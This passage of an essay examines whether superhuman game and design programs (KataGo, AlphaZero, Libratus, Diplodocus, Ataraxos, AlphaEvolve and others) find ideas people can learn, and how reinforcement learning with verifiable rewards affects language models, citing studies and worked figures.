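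Perplexity also doesn't separate quantitative from qualitative superiority. Two very different improvements to a model could each reduce its perplexity on a 1,000-token text by about 7%. The first gives the model more facts, raising the probability it assigns to 100 names from 10% to 20%. The second gives it better insight, making it almost certain of ten decisive steps in an argument that it previously gave odds of 1 in 1,000 each. Anyone with a library could match the first improvement, but the second might be beyond any number of people.

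Perplexity also misses most forms of quantity. It depends only on the probability a model gives to each token, so it doesn't change when a thousand copies work together, when a copy works for a month instead of a minute, or when a copy runs ten times faster.

A measure closer to handicap stones would give the advantage to people. Researchers could set a task whose answers can be checked exactly, then add experts or give them more time until they match the model. If ten times as many hours were enough, the model's lead on that task would be quantitative. If the experts made no progress however many people or hours were added, that would be evidence of a qualitative lead. Such tests would be expensive and would cover only one task at a time, but they would help distinguish quantitative leads from qualitative ones.

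## Can people learn what superhuman game programs know?

Experts who can't match a program by thinking longer may still be able to learn from it. If they can, its ideas are ones people hadn't discovered but can understand. Poker players have also borrowed ideas from programs, but Go has much fuller records, including archives of professional games from before and after the programs appeared. Go professionals have studied heavily with the programs since 2017.

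### How professional play changed

Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, examined more than 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021, all from the first 60 moves of a game. For each one, KataGo chose its own move in the same position, and the researchers compared the win rates after the two moves. This took 10,000 simulated game patterns per decision, or 58 billion in total. They scored each human move with a decision quality index:

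decision quality = 100% − (win rate after KataGo's move − win rate after the human move)

If KataGo's move gives a 52% chance of winning and the professional's gives 49%, the score is 97%.

The comparison between years controlled for who was playing, so an influx of stronger newcomers would not count as improvement. Decision quality hardly changed from 1950 to 2016, then rose by about 0.6 percentage points per move. Over the 30 moves each player makes in the first 60, that adds up to about 18 percentage points of winning probability, as estimated by KataGo.

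The long flat period is good evidence that the programs' advantage was qualitative. *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* (Beheim, 2025) analyses an archive of professional games that includes 881 players for 1946–1972 and 3,334 for 1992–2015. Part of that growth may reflect better records, but many more people were studying the game, and they found little of what KataGo rates highly. Professionals then made large gains within a few years of gaining access to the programs.

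Choi, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *How Does AI Improve Human Decision-Making?*, found a similar jump in 750,990 moves from 2015 to 2019. Before the first open program of this kind came out in February 2017, a professional's move was on average 2.47 points of winning probability worse than the program's. Afterwards the gap was about 30% smaller. Players made fewer serious errors, and younger players improved more than older ones. Bilalić, Graf and Vaci (2024), in *Computers and chess masters*, describe a natural experiment suggesting that the programs caused the improvement. Korean players in the army, who had no access to the programs, did not improve significantly, while their peers outside the army did.

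These studies use a Go program to judge players' moves. According to Kowatek's *Humans have improved at Go since AIs have become best*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell finds it unsurprising that people who train with machines play more moves that a machine rates highly. The army comparison doesn't remove this objection, because players without a program would not have learned to play its highly rated moves either. But KataGo is far stronger than any professional, so the moves it rates highly are worth learning. Choi and colleagues also found that the improvement in moves helped players win, and winning doesn't depend on a program's rating.

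### Did new moves cause the improvement?

Shin and colleagues measured each game's novelty by finding the first move that produced a sequence not seen earlier in the archive and subtracting that move's number from 60. A game whose first new sequence came at move 10, for example, scored 50. Scores had been slowly falling, because each year's games added to the stock of known sequences, but they rose sharply once the programs arrived. ZME Science reports that 63% of games showed novel strategies in 2015 and 88% in 2018. Those figures must use a stricter test than the index, since 99% of openings differ from all earlier games by move 21.

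The paper's title attributes the improvement to novelty, but the evidence for that is weak. Before superhuman programs, the novel move in a game was on average 0.61 points worse than other moves, after controlling for the player and the stage of the game. Afterwards it was still 0.09 points worse. Scientific American's *AI's Victories in Go Inspire Better Human Game Playing* says that new moves now contribute more to decision quality, but by these numbers they have improved more than familiar moves and are still slightly worse.

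Each game also has only one novel move by this definition. If the novel move improved by 1.1 points and the other 59 by 0.6 each, the novel move accounts for about 3% of the total gain. Trying new ideas might still have helped players with the moves that followed, but Shin and colleagues leave open whether novelty caused the improvement.

### Memorisation or understanding?

Several tests by Shin and colleagues suggest that professionals did more than memorise the programs' openings. About 40% of the human moves matched KataGo's first choice, but the remaining moves showed a similar improvement. Moves 21 to 50 improved too, although by then almost every game has reached a position that nobody has seen before. Players also replied better just after an opponent had departed from KataGo's choices.

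Novelty also rose in two further tests. In one, the researchers counted only new moves that differed from KataGo's choice. In the other, they added 600,000 moves by a program to the archive and dated them just before AlphaGo's victory, so that a move copied from them would no longer count as new.

These results rule out the simplest kind of memorisation, in which a player repeats an opening for the whole board. They are weaker evidence against memorisation of shorter sequences. Go players learn corner sequences as units, and a familiar one can begin at move 25 even when the whole-board position is new. A player may also have memorised KataGo's second choice, or another program's first, and the tests would count that as the player's own idea. The sample is also limited, since 600,000 moves make only about 10,000 openings of 60 moves, probably far fewer than professionals have explored with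 their own programs.

Brinkmann and colleagues (2022), in *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission*, note that since 2017 professional Go players have chosen the same move as a program like AlphaGo Zero much more often, and suggest that the players copy its solutions. But this agreement had already been growing over 300 years of recorded games, before there were any such programs to copy, so with enough time people might have found some of these ideas themselves.

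Professionals have probably both memorised fragments of the programs' play and improved their own judgement. Testing them on pairs of similar positions, as suggested for move 37, could distinguish memorisation from better judgement. Players who had only memorised a popular sequence would play it even when stones elsewhere on the board make it wrong.

### Which human ideas AlphaGo Zero kept

AlphaGo Zero trained without human games, so its training was an independent check on what people had worked out. People had refined joseki, the standard sequences for playing in a corner, over many centuries. In *AI Finds A Way*, Silver says that in 40 days of training AlphaGo Zero discovered all the joseki that humans played, then dropped some in favour of its own. Professionals now study the program's own sequences, and some have become standard.

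Silver says "all", but the 2017 paper on AlphaGo Zero illustrates only five. The paper also mentions that the program learned surprisingly late about ladders, which are zigzag chases across the board that human beginners learn in their first lessons. The program therefore learned much of what humans know, but in a different order.

In an earlier example, a professional adopted an AlphaGo line that went against human preference. The Magic Sword is a famously complex family of joseki in which one player usually gets the corner and the other the side. Baker and Fan, writing for DeepMind, report that AlphaGo often gave up access to the outside in return for territory. Most players would have rejected this because it leaves the opponent with a powerful wall. AlphaGo then played as though the wall was less valuable than it looked and could even be attacked. Kim Jiseok, one of Korea's top professionals,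 soon played the line in a tournament and won. He could evidently use the idea without the program's help, though one win doesn't prove the line is good.

After losing to AlphaGo Master in 2017, Ke Jie said that "not a single human has touched the edge of the truth of Go" (quoted in Gobet and Sala, 2019, *How Artificial Intelligence Can Help Us Understand Human Creativity*). Beheim's study of 118,348 games since 1600 suggests he was too harsh, at least about openings. The mix of opening moves changed unusually fast in 2018, but the pace soon returned to its earlier level, and no new family of openings appeared. Beheim concludes that people and programs had largely converged.

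Players may have kept their new moves despite the slowdown. Beheim compares each year with the year before, so his measure falls once everyone has adopted a change. His main analysis also covers only the first two moves of a game, and an idea like move 37 comes much later. But he found no new clusters when he mapped the first 50 moves either.

### Human concepts inside AlphaZero

People can copy a program's moves without knowing why it plays them, so researchers have looked for the reasons inside the program's neural network. They have mostly studied AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself.

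One method is probing. Researchers show the network many positions and record its activations, the numbers its units produce. They fit a simple formula that predicts a human concept, such as how safe a king is, from those numbers. If the formula also works on new positions, the network contains information about the concept.

McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues used this method in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021) and found many human concepts in AlphaZero. Many of these became predictable at around the same stage of training, when the program's knowledge of openings was also developing quickly. So at least some of a superhuman program's knowledge overlaps with ours. But a probe can only find concepts that people have already named, and finding a concept doesn't prove that the program uses it to choose moves.

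### Teaching new concepts to four grandmasters

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, searched for concepts that people had not named. They compared the line of play that AlphaZero's search preferred in a position with a line it rated as worse. For each step t, let z⁺ₜ be the network's activations along the preferred line and z⁻ₜ those along the other. They then looked for a list of weights v, with as few non-zero entries as possible, such that

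v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ at every step

The product v · z, a weighted sum of the activations, measures how strongly a concept is present. The condition therefore picks out a concept that is present at least as strongly throughout the plan AlphaZero chose as in the one it rejected. A second version reverses the inequality to find concepts that AlphaZero avoids.

Most of the candidate concepts are useless or already known, so Schut and colleagues filtered them. First, they trained an early, weaker version of AlphaZero on positions that illustrate a concept, and kept the concept if the training helped on positions that version had not seen. This removed 97.6% of the candidates. They then tried to rebuild each remaining concept from patterns in the network's activations on human games and on AlphaZero's own games. They kept it only if AlphaZero's games always gave the better match, which removed 27.1%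 of the rest. About 17 of every 1,000 candidates passed both filters.

Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then tried to learn 13 of the surviving concepts, three or four each. They first attempted puzzles based on these concepts, then studied AlphaZero's solutions, and finally attempted new puzzles based on the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were. A solution counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

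| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| Total | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop straight to a good central square. AlphaZero first used the bishop to provoke a pawn advance in front of the enemy king, then retreated the bishop to the same square. A few moves later it gave up its queen for a bishop and a knight, which players normally consider a bad trade. The sacrifice works because the pawn has advanced. If the pawn had not advanced, White would be lost. A strong player can follow this once someone points it out. The grandmasters called such ideas "clever" but "not natural".

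Scores improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed level on three and fell on two. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept. Schut and colleagues give a standard error of 0.12, which looks too small, because the usual formula gives at least 0.32 for that pattern of gains and losses. The average gain could still be up to 2.7 standard errors above zero, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation.

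It is less clear what the grandmasters learned. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that seeing a dozen strange solutions may have prompted the grandmasters to look for strange moves in general. The researchers could have tested this by having a second group study AlphaZero's solutions to unrelated puzzles before taking the same final test. They did run this kind of control with the weaker version of AlphaZero, which improved much more when it studied positions that illustrated the concept than when it studied random ones. They considered the human test a proof of concept because it included only four grandmasters. They didn't test whether the grandmasters remembered the ideas a month later or won more games.

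The preprint *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023) says that AlphaZero's extra knowledge is "ultimately not beyond human grasp". The experiment supports this only for the concepts it tested, which the researchers had selected because they were easy to teach to a weaker program. People may be able to learn some of the discarded concepts too, but nobody has tried to teach them.

### Programs that explain their moves

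A program that could explain its moves in words might teach people faster. In 2026 two groups built language models that play at a high level and comment on their own moves.

Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen (2026), in *Language Models That Play Chess and Explain Their Moves*, connected a strong chess network called Leela to a small language model. In each training round, the combined model, QUEEN, explained the positions after three promising moves, another language model merged those explanations into one for the original position, and QUEEN trained on the result. After seven rounds, its estimated rating had risen from 1,782 to 2,697, close to the median grandmaster's 2,730 on the same scale.

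QUEEN's first move was sound in 97% of ordinary positions, but in a third of them the continuation it predicted contained a serious mistake. It scored only 2.76 out of 5 for describing chess ideas correctly, compared with 3.61 for GPT-5.6 Sol, a much weaker player. GPT-5.6 Sol was also the judge, so its own score may be too high. QUEEN remains weaker than Leela alone, and Bhaskar and colleagues call the difference a "verbalization debt". The missing strength may reflect the knowledge that people most need explained.

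Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) trained the second model, LoGos, to play Go. They used KataGo's analysis and worked reasoning from mathematics and programming, followed by reinforcement learning. Their paper, *Mixing Expert Knowledge*, reports that LoGos plays about as well as a professional. Strong amateurs judged 226 of its answers and found 96.5% of the moves correct, but only a little over half of the explanations.

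### Are the explanations faithful?

An explanation is faithful if it describes how the program actually chose the move. The amateurs' verdicts give some reason to doubt that LoGos's explanations are faithful. Its move was right in 121 of 125 cases (97%) when its explanation was right, and in 37 of 40 (93%) when its explanation was wrong. If the move depended on the stated reasons, wrong reasons should have led to more bad moves. Forty cases are too few to be sure, and some explanations may have been judged wrong only because LoGos misused a Go term. But its reinforcement learning rewarded good moves and accurate win rates, and did not reward true explanations.

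Bhaskar and colleagues tested whether QUEEN was just copying Leela's preferred move and inventing a reason for it. In 1,000 positions with at least five nearly equal moves, QUEEN chose a different move from Leela 54% of the time. So QUEEN doesn't always copy Leela, but this doesn't show that its written reasons produced its choice. A language model writes its text in order, so nothing it writes after naming a move can have influenced that move. In the paper's printed example, most of the reasons come after the move.

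Researchers could directly test whether a model's reasoning affects its move by changing the reasoning and checking whether the move changes too. LoGos reasons before it answers, so they could replace a correct claim about a group of stones with a false one and let the model continue from there. If it still chose the same move, the claim probably had little effect on the choice.

An unfaithful explanation, one that misdescribes how the program found the move, can still teach a student if it is true of the position and helps in the next game. Faithfulness matters more to someone deciding whether to trust the program in a new situation. Neither group measured whether people who read the explanations went on to play better.

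### What players haven't learned

Top professionals still lose games without a handicap to the programs they study, and the best of them needed a two-stone handicap to win a match in 2026. In the study by Choi and colleagues, about 70% of the original gap per move remained after the programs came out. Players improved most early in the game, where positions resemble ones they have studied. Later, they have to judge positions they haven't studied with a program.

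Part of the remaining gap is quantitative, because even a professional who had learned all of a program's ideas couldn't match its search. The rest may consist of many small judgements that are hard to teach one at a time.

Schut and colleagues suggest that the grandmasters in their study might have learned more with unlimited time and the chance to try out moves against AlphaZero. Go professionals have had roughly those conditions for more than nine years. They can play any move against a program at home and see its reply immediately. They have become much better, but they are still weaker than the programs.

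## Have other games and design problems produced the same kind of novelty?

Programs have found strategies in chess, poker, Diplomacy and Stratego that experts had overlooked or rejected. They have also found new designs in algebra, optics and electronics. Like move 37, most of the new game strategies were kinds of play that people already knew and had learned to avoid. One of the designs did something that its programmer had thought impossible.

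### Long-term sacrifices in chess

Chess players count material, the total value of each side's pieces, with a pawn worth one point and a queen about nine. Human experts have always sacrificed material, but usually for a quick attack or some other gain they can calculate. AlphaZero gave up pawns and even pieces for a better position whose benefits might appear only dozens of moves later.

AlphaZero trained by self-play for about nine hours. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2018), in *AlphaZero*, then had it play 1,000 games against Stockfish, a champion chess program that judged positions by rules people had written. AlphaZero won 155 games and lost six. The other 839 were draws, so it scored 57%, which corresponds to a lead of only about 50 Elo points. It examined about 60,000 positions per second and Stockfish about 60 million, so the lead did not come from looking at more positions. (AlphaZero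 did have four special chips for running its network.)

David Silver recalls in MIT Technology Review's *How AlphaZero has rewritten the rules of game play on its own* (2019) that in one game AlphaZero gave up four pawns in a row and offered a fifth while Stockfish rated its own position as winning. A trace of this approach to material also appears inside the network. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* reports that Stockfish's material score became harder to predict from the network's later layers after about 100,000 training steps.

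Grandmasters soon understood the new ideas well enough to use them. Peter Heine Nielsen, who coached the world champion Magnus Carlsen, explains several of them in *When Magnus met AlphaZero* (2019). One is to push the pawn at the edge of the board until it stands next to the enemy king's shelter, where it restricts the king for the rest of the game, even after the queens are traded. Another is to value a king's freedom to move as well as the cover around it. Against Levon Aronian in 2019, Carlsen castled towards the more open side of the board, which left his king with four free squares and Aronian's with two. Carlsen said that year that he had become "a very different player in terms of style", and credited AlphaZero and the grandmaster Daniil Dubov for the change.

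Using the ideas was not enough to win. Aronian held a draw, and so did Shakhriyar Mamedyarov when Carlsen used the edge pawn against him. In Marginal Revolution's *AlphaZero Ideas* (2022), the economist Tyler Cowen says he thinks the ideas have barely improved the quality of top players' moves, and that studying endgames with an ordinary program would help good players much more. He adds that many weak players had always liked pushing the edge pawn, though perhaps for the wrong reasons.

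AlphaZero's style may also extend a trend already present in human play. *AI sustains higher strategic tension than humans in chess* (2025) measured how densely the pieces attack and defend each other during a game. Among human players, this tension rises steadily with rating, as stronger players tolerate more unresolved complexity. The best programs keep it high for longer than grandmasters do.

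### Overbets in poker

Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm built Libratus at Carnegie Mellon University to play two-player no-limit Texas hold'em, a form of poker in which players can bet any amount up to all their chips. It developed its strategy by playing against itself, with chips won as the measure of success. In January 2017 it beat four leading professionals over 120,000 hands by about $1.8 million in chips, or roughly $15 per hand.

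Brown recalls in *AI Finds A Way* that the professionals received a log every evening of all the cards Libratus had held that day, and still lost. The size of its bets surprised them most. With $100 in the pot, people usually bet between $25 and $100, or perhaps $150 if they felt adventurous. Libratus sometimes bet around $10,000. Players call a bet larger than the pot an overbet.

A simplified case shows why this can work. Suppose the pot holds $100 and the bettor has either the best possible hand or nothing. An opponent who calls a $100 bet risks $100 to win $200, and breaks even if a third of the bets are bluffs. The bettor can therefore add 50 bluffs to every 100 strong hands before calling becomes profitable. Against a $10,000 bet, the opponent risks $10,000 to win $10,100, so the bettor can add 99 bluffs. At these proportions the opponent does no better by calling than by folding, and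 the bettor takes the pot with 199 hands instead of 150.

The benefit depends on the proportion of bluffs to strong hands. Opponents gain by calling if the bettor bluffs too often, and if the bettor bluffs too rarely, opponents fold and the strong hands earn little. Brown says that top players had ignored overbets because they associated them with bad players, who bet everything for no reason. The professionals who lost to Libratus said they would use overbets more, and overbets have since become much more popular in high-stakes games. The overbet was rare among experts, strong and easy to explain, though hard to carry out well.

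### Risky alliances in Diplomacy

In the board game Diplomacy, seven players each control a European power before the First World War. They write their orders in secret and reveal them at the same time, and they need allies to do well. In 2022 Meta introduced Diplodocus, a program for a version called Gunboat, in which players may not talk and must infer each other's intentions from their moves. Its training combined self-play with a penalty for departing too far from how people play. In a tournament of 200 games with 62 human participants, two versions of Diplodocus had higher average scores than all other participants who played more than two games.

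Markus Zijlstra, an expert Diplomacy player who worked with Meta on a related program, describes Diplodocus's strategies in *AI Finds A Way*. People normally play Germany as a land power, but Diplodocus built fleets and sent them against Scandinavia, which left Germany's western border open to France. Most French players didn't attack, because they thought a Germany with fleets was no threat to them. As England, Diplodocus once abandoned its entire homeland, the only place where it could build new units, and moved into areas that were easier to defend. It later retook the homeland and finished in a very strong position.

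Zijlstra has copied some of this. When under attack, he now pushes into safe areas such as Scandinavia and Iberia rather than defending his home territory, and in one tournament this helped him keep up with the program for a long time. But he still doesn't play the full German opening, because it stakes everything on France's cooperation before France has shown any sign of cooperating. Experienced players learn to wait and see who is friendly, which gives more consistent results. He suspects that he and other experts would raise their average scores by adopting the opening, but he hates the idea of throwing away a game he would otherwise do well in.

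Zijlstra understands the strategy and believes in it, but he rejects it because avoiding a disaster matters more to him than a better average result. People could play this way with the kind of judgement they already have if they tolerated more risk.

The opening's strength also depends on how the other players behave, whereas a sound move in Go is good against any reply. The German fleets work because French players leave the border alone, and those players would probably learn to attack if the opening became common.

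### Bluffs in Stratego

Stratego is a war game in which each player arranges 40 pieces whose ranks the opponent can't see, and tries to capture the other side's flag. There are more than 10^33 possible arrangements. *Superhuman AI for Stratego Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning and Test-Time Search* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025) describes Ataraxos, a program trained for less than $8,000. By the paper's estimate, DeepMind's earlier attempt, DeepNash, would have cost $3 million to $4.5 million at 2025 prices. DeepNash lost to most of the highest-ranked people it faced at the 2023 world championship. In 20 games against Pim Niemeijer, a four-time world champion, Ataraxos won 15, drew four and lost one.

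Players noticed many differences from human play. Ataraxos more often puts valuable pieces near the front and its flag in a back corner, which people consider hard to defend. It moves in ways that make its pieces hard to identify, and it tries some bluffs that people consider far too risky. Experts can list these habits but are less able to explain why those habits succeed. They also reported that the program seems "preternaturally lucky", always having the right piece in the right place, which is how a skill might look to opponents who can't see where it comes from.

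Very little of the Stratego program's skill comes from looking ahead. Its network alone, which takes about four milliseconds per move, was rated 2,095 on the researchers' scale. Adding search raised the rating to 2,218, a gain of 123 points, whereas search gave AlphaGo Zero more than 2,000 points. The two scales aren't strictly comparable, because chance plays a larger part in Stratego, which compresses rating differences.

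Sokota and colleagues also tested the network without search against top players in Barrage, a shorter variant. It won 50-game series against the players ranked first, third and fourth in the world. It beat Niemeijer by only 26 to 21 with three draws, which could be luck, but it beat the other two clearly. This is better evidence of superior judgement than anything from Go, where a network without search is much weaker than the best professionals.

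### AlphaStar and the pull of human play

DeepMind's AlphaStar, from 2019, stayed closer to human play. It played StarCraft II, a game in which players gather resources, build armies and fight in real time. DeepMind first trained AlphaStar to imitate nearly a million human games and then used reinforcement learning. In this second stage, DeepMind also rewarded the program for constructing buildings and units in the order people do, and penalized it for departing from the choices it had learned by imitation.

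The designers did this because StarCraft offers an enormous number of possible actions at every step, and a game lasts thousands of steps. A program that explores at random almost never finds a sensible long plan, so it is rarely rewarded for one. AlphaStar eventually ranked above 99.8% of human players, but without a clear lead over the best professionals. The professionals noticed a few odd habits, such as building more workers than usual, but AlphaStar's overall plans were recognisably human.

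A penalty for straying from human play doesn't rule out new strategies, since Diplodocus had one too and still found some. AlphaStar also differed from the other programs in many ways, so we can't tell from its results how much the human examples held it back. Without them it would probably have been much weaker.

### Multiplying matrices with fewer steps

A matrix is a rectangular grid of numbers, and computers spend much of their time multiplying matrices. The school method needs 64 multiplications for two 4×4 matrices. In 1969 the mathematician Volker Strassen found a way to multiply 2×2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight, by adding and subtracting some of the entries first. A 4×4 matrix consists of four 2×2 blocks, so using his method on the blocks, and again each time two blocks are multiplied, takes 7 × 7 = 49 multiplications.

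In 2025 AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4×4 matrices of complex numbers using 48 multiplications. A language model repeatedly rewrote a program that searches for such methods, and an automatic test scored each version by how few multiplications its methods needed. Hassabis compares this discovery to move 37.

In 1968, Shmuel Winograd published a method that also uses 48 multiplications, but it relies on a × b being equal to b × a. That holds for numbers but not for matrices, so nobody can apply the method to blocks within a larger matrix, where the big savings come from, as they can with AlphaEvolve's method. *Fast matrix multiplication via recursive 4x4x4:48 algorithms into practice* (Dumas, Pernet and colleagues, 2026) also lists an earlier result of 47, which DeepMind's AlphaTensor found in 2022, but it works only in arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0.

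Mathematicians improved on AlphaEvolve's result within weeks. *A non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4x4 matrices using 48 non-complex multiplications* (2025) removed the need for complex numbers, so the method now works wherever one can divide by two. Dumas and colleagues have since reduced the number of additions and other simple operations from 315 to 204.

One multiplication in 49 is a saving of 2%, but it accumulates when the method works on blocks within blocks. For matrices with 4,096 rows, the six levels together save about 12% of the multiplications. The additions cancel much of this gain. For large matrices with n rows, the main part of the total cost is about

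- 6 × n^2.8074 for the standard refinement of Strassen's method
- 10.84 × n^2.7925 for the 2025 version with 48 multiplications
- 7.375 × n^2.7925 for the 2026 version

By these formulas, the 2025 version would take less computation than Strassen's only for matrices with more than 10^17 rows, and the 2026 version only for those with more than about a million. If both methods first convert the matrices into a more convenient form, the constants fall to 5 and 5.67, and the break-even point falls to about 4,500 rows, not counting the work of converting them. So the practical gain was close to nothing at first, and people have since increased it.

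The evidence of rarity is better here than for move 37, because mathematicians had known about Strassen's 49-product method for 56 years and had a strong incentive to beat it. The result is also easy to verify by multiplying out the 48 products and checking that they combine to give the matrix product. Mathematicians understand its structure well enough to simplify it, and one of the 2026 versions treats the two input matrices the same way, apart from order and signs. But the list of products doesn't show why 48 are enough, or whether fewer would do.

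### Experiments in quantum optics

In 2014 the physicist Mario Krenn wrote a program to design experiments with entangled photons, particles of light whose properties are linked. As he recounts in *AI Finds A Way*, the program combined lasers, crystals, beam splitters and other components at random, calculated the resulting quantum state, and reported any arrangement that entangled all the photons as strongly as possible. It also added useful arrangements to its list of components so later designs could build on them.

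Krenn gave the program two crystals, each able to produce a pair of photons with three possible colours. Two pairs with three options each allow 3 × 3 = 9 combinations, so he thought nine-dimensional entanglement was the limit. A week later, the program had found a design with ten dimensions.

Krenn and his supervisor, Anton Zeilinger, needed several days to work out why. Krenn had assumed that each crystal would produce one pair of photons. In the program's design, a single crystal produces all four photons, but quantum mechanics does not determine which crystal, so the photons' origin becomes another property that can be entangled.

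The physicist Leonard Mandel had used a similar technique in the early 1990s, but nobody had connected it with complex entanglement, and Krenn didn't know about it. Once Krenn and his colleagues understood the design, they extended it to many other cases by hand. They also noticed that the number of ways to combine the photon sources grew as 1, 1, 6, 6240, which matched a known sequence in the mathematics of networks. That link has led to further discoveries, and several groups have confirmed some of the predictions in the laboratory.

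The program was simple and used no neural network or trained judgement. A patient physicist could have done the same calculations, so its superiority was quantitative. But it found an idea that an expert had ruled out, because his assumption about the crystals did not limit which arrangements it tried. So an idea can be surprising and fruitful without coming from a better kind of thinking.

### Designs that engineers can't explain or won't use

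In 1996 Adrian Thompson, a researcher at the University of Sussex, used simulated evolution to design a circuit that could tell a low tone from a high one. A computer generated random settings for 100 cells of a programmable chip and tested each version on the real chip. It kept, combined and altered the best ones, and repeated the process for several thousand generations. The final circuit worked without a clock, the component engineers normally use to time the signal. Some of its cells had no visible connection to the output, yet the circuit performed worse when Thompson disabled them. He and a colleague could later explain only part of how it worked.

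The circuit also did worse on another area of the same chip, which suggests that it depended on tiny physical peculiarities of the cells where it had evolved. This reliance on accidental details made it hard to explain and less useful than a circuit an engineer could understand and copy.

Engineers had the opposite experience with a controller that DeepMind trained for a tokamak, a fusion reactor that holds hot plasma in place with magnetic coils. In *AI Finds A Way*, the project's lead researcher, Martin Riedmiller, recalls that the controller kept the plasma stable using coils meant for another purpose. The plasma physicists understood the strategy but had avoided it because it put heavy mechanical strain on the machine, and they asked DeepMind not to use it again. The researchers retrained the controller without those coils, and it still succeeded.

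The table compares all the cases by rarity, strength and intelligibility:

| Case | Rare? | Strong? | Intelligible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero's sacrifices | Familiar in kind, unusual in how long the return took | 155 wins and 6 losses against Stockfish | Yes, and Carlsen used the ideas |
| Libratus's overbets | Experts avoided them | Beat four professionals | Yes |
| Diplodocus's openings | Experts avoided them | Best average in its tournament | Yes, but Zijlstra finds them too risky |
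| Ataraxos's style | Many unusual habits | 15 wins and 1 loss against a world champion | Partly |
| AlphaStar's play | Mostly not | Above 99.8% of players, with no clear lead over the best | Mostly |
| AlphaEvolve's 48 multiplications | Not found in 56 years | One fewer than Strassen | Easy to check and partly understood |
| Krenn's experiment | Its programmer thought it impossible | Ten dimensions instead of nine | Yes, after a few days |
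| Thompson's circuit | No engineer would design it | Worked, but best in one spot | Only partly |
| Tokamak controller | Engineers avoided it | Worked, at the risk of damage | Yes |

### Fixed rules, cheap trials and an exact score

All the successful searches had fixed rules, easy trials and an exact score. The rules of chess and the laws of algebra don't change, and Krenn's simulator modelled what every optical component does to a photon, so a computer could test ideas without a person or a laboratory. Chess results, poker chips and the number of multiplications are all unambiguous measures of success.

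Each trial can take very little computing time. Ataraxos learned from 163 million finished games. At half an hour per game, one person would need more than 9,000 years to play that many. For the computer game Generals.io, Straka, Lisý and Schmid built a simulator that runs more than 40 million frames per second on a single graphics processor (*Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, 2026). Their program trained for a week on four processors, with only wins and losses as reward, and beat the two strongest human players 189–67 and 32–18.

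Low-stakes trials matter because a good new strategy often does badly at first. An overbet loses money until the player gets the mix of bluffs right, and a long-term sacrifice just loses a pawn if the follow-up is inaccurate. A professional who experiments with either will lose for a while and may reasonably conclude that the idea is bad. A program can lose a hundred thousand games with almost no consequences while it learns the skills that make the idea work. This would explain why so many of the new strategies were things that beginners do and experts have given up.

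The score can be noisy as long as it is right on average. One hand of poker is weak evidence of who played better, but millions of hands are strong evidence. In Diplomacy, the score also depends on the other players. A program that trained only against itself could settle on signals that people don't understand, which is a good reason to keep its play close to human play.

Problems arose when one of the conditions was missing. The tokamak controller's score left out the strain on the machine, so the training produced a strategy that was good only by that score. Thompson's rules weren't really fixed, because the cells of a real chip differ slightly. Sokota and colleagues accordingly hope for practical use only on problems for which someone can build a fast and accurate simulator.

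### One method, many separate systems

The same training method works in many games, but each trained system plays only its own game well. AlphaZero used a single algorithm to learn chess, shogi (a Japanese relative of chess) and Go, but it started from random play each time. Training took about nine hours for chess, 12 hours for shogi and 13 days for Go. *Learning to Play* notes that a network trained on chess or shogi can't play Go well.

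Sokota and colleagues also used their method to set new records for programs in Hanabi, a cooperative card game, and dou dizhu, a Chinese card game, but they again had to train new networks. Even within Stratego, they used one network to arrange the pieces and another to move them.

People are much more flexible. Silver said in the 2019 interview that if someone changes the rules of a game, a human doesn't need another 2,000 years to work out how to play. A chess master who takes up a variant with one altered rule keeps most of what they know. Hassabis similarly calls DeepMind's scientific models "highly specialized" and argues that the biggest scientific problems need systems that can connect different subjects.

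AlphaEvolve is a partial exception, because the language model that writes its programs was not built for matrices. DeepMind has also tried it on data centres and quantum computing. But somebody has to write an automatic test for each new problem before the search can begin.

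## Does reinforcement learning give language models new strategies or select ones they had?

Developers train today's large language models in much the same order as DeepMind trained AlphaGo. They first train a base model to predict human text, as AlphaGo's policy network first learned to predict human moves. They then apply reinforcement learning on problems whose answers can be checked exactly, such as maths problems with known answers or programming tasks with tests. The model writes out its reasoning and an answer, and training makes the reasoning that led to correct answers more likely. Researchers call this second stage reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR.

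In Go, reinforcement learning took the program beyond its human examples. If it does the same for language models, they should find their own equivalents of move 37 wherever their answers can be checked. But the training might only make a model more likely to use solutions it could already produce. The gains would then be quantitative, because the model would solve the same range of problems in fewer attempts.

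### Giving both models many tries

Researchers test this with pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If the base model catches up with the trained one as k grows, training probably only made existing solutions more likely. For a problem that a model solves with probability p per attempt, pass@k is the repeated-sampling formula, 1 − (1 − p)^k. Researchers don't know p, so they collect n attempts, count the c correct ones, and calculate

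pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The fraction is the chance that k attempts picked from the n are all wrong. If 2 of 256 attempts are correct, for example, pass@128 is about 75%.

Suppose a test has eight easier problems and two harder ones. On each attempt, the base model has a 20% chance of solving an easier problem and a 2% chance of solving a harder one. Training raises the chance to 80% for the easier problems but lowers it to zero for the harder ones.

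| Attempts per problem | Base model solves | Trained model solves |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 64% |
| 10 | 75% | 80% |
| 13 | 80% | 80% |
| 100 | 97% | 80% |

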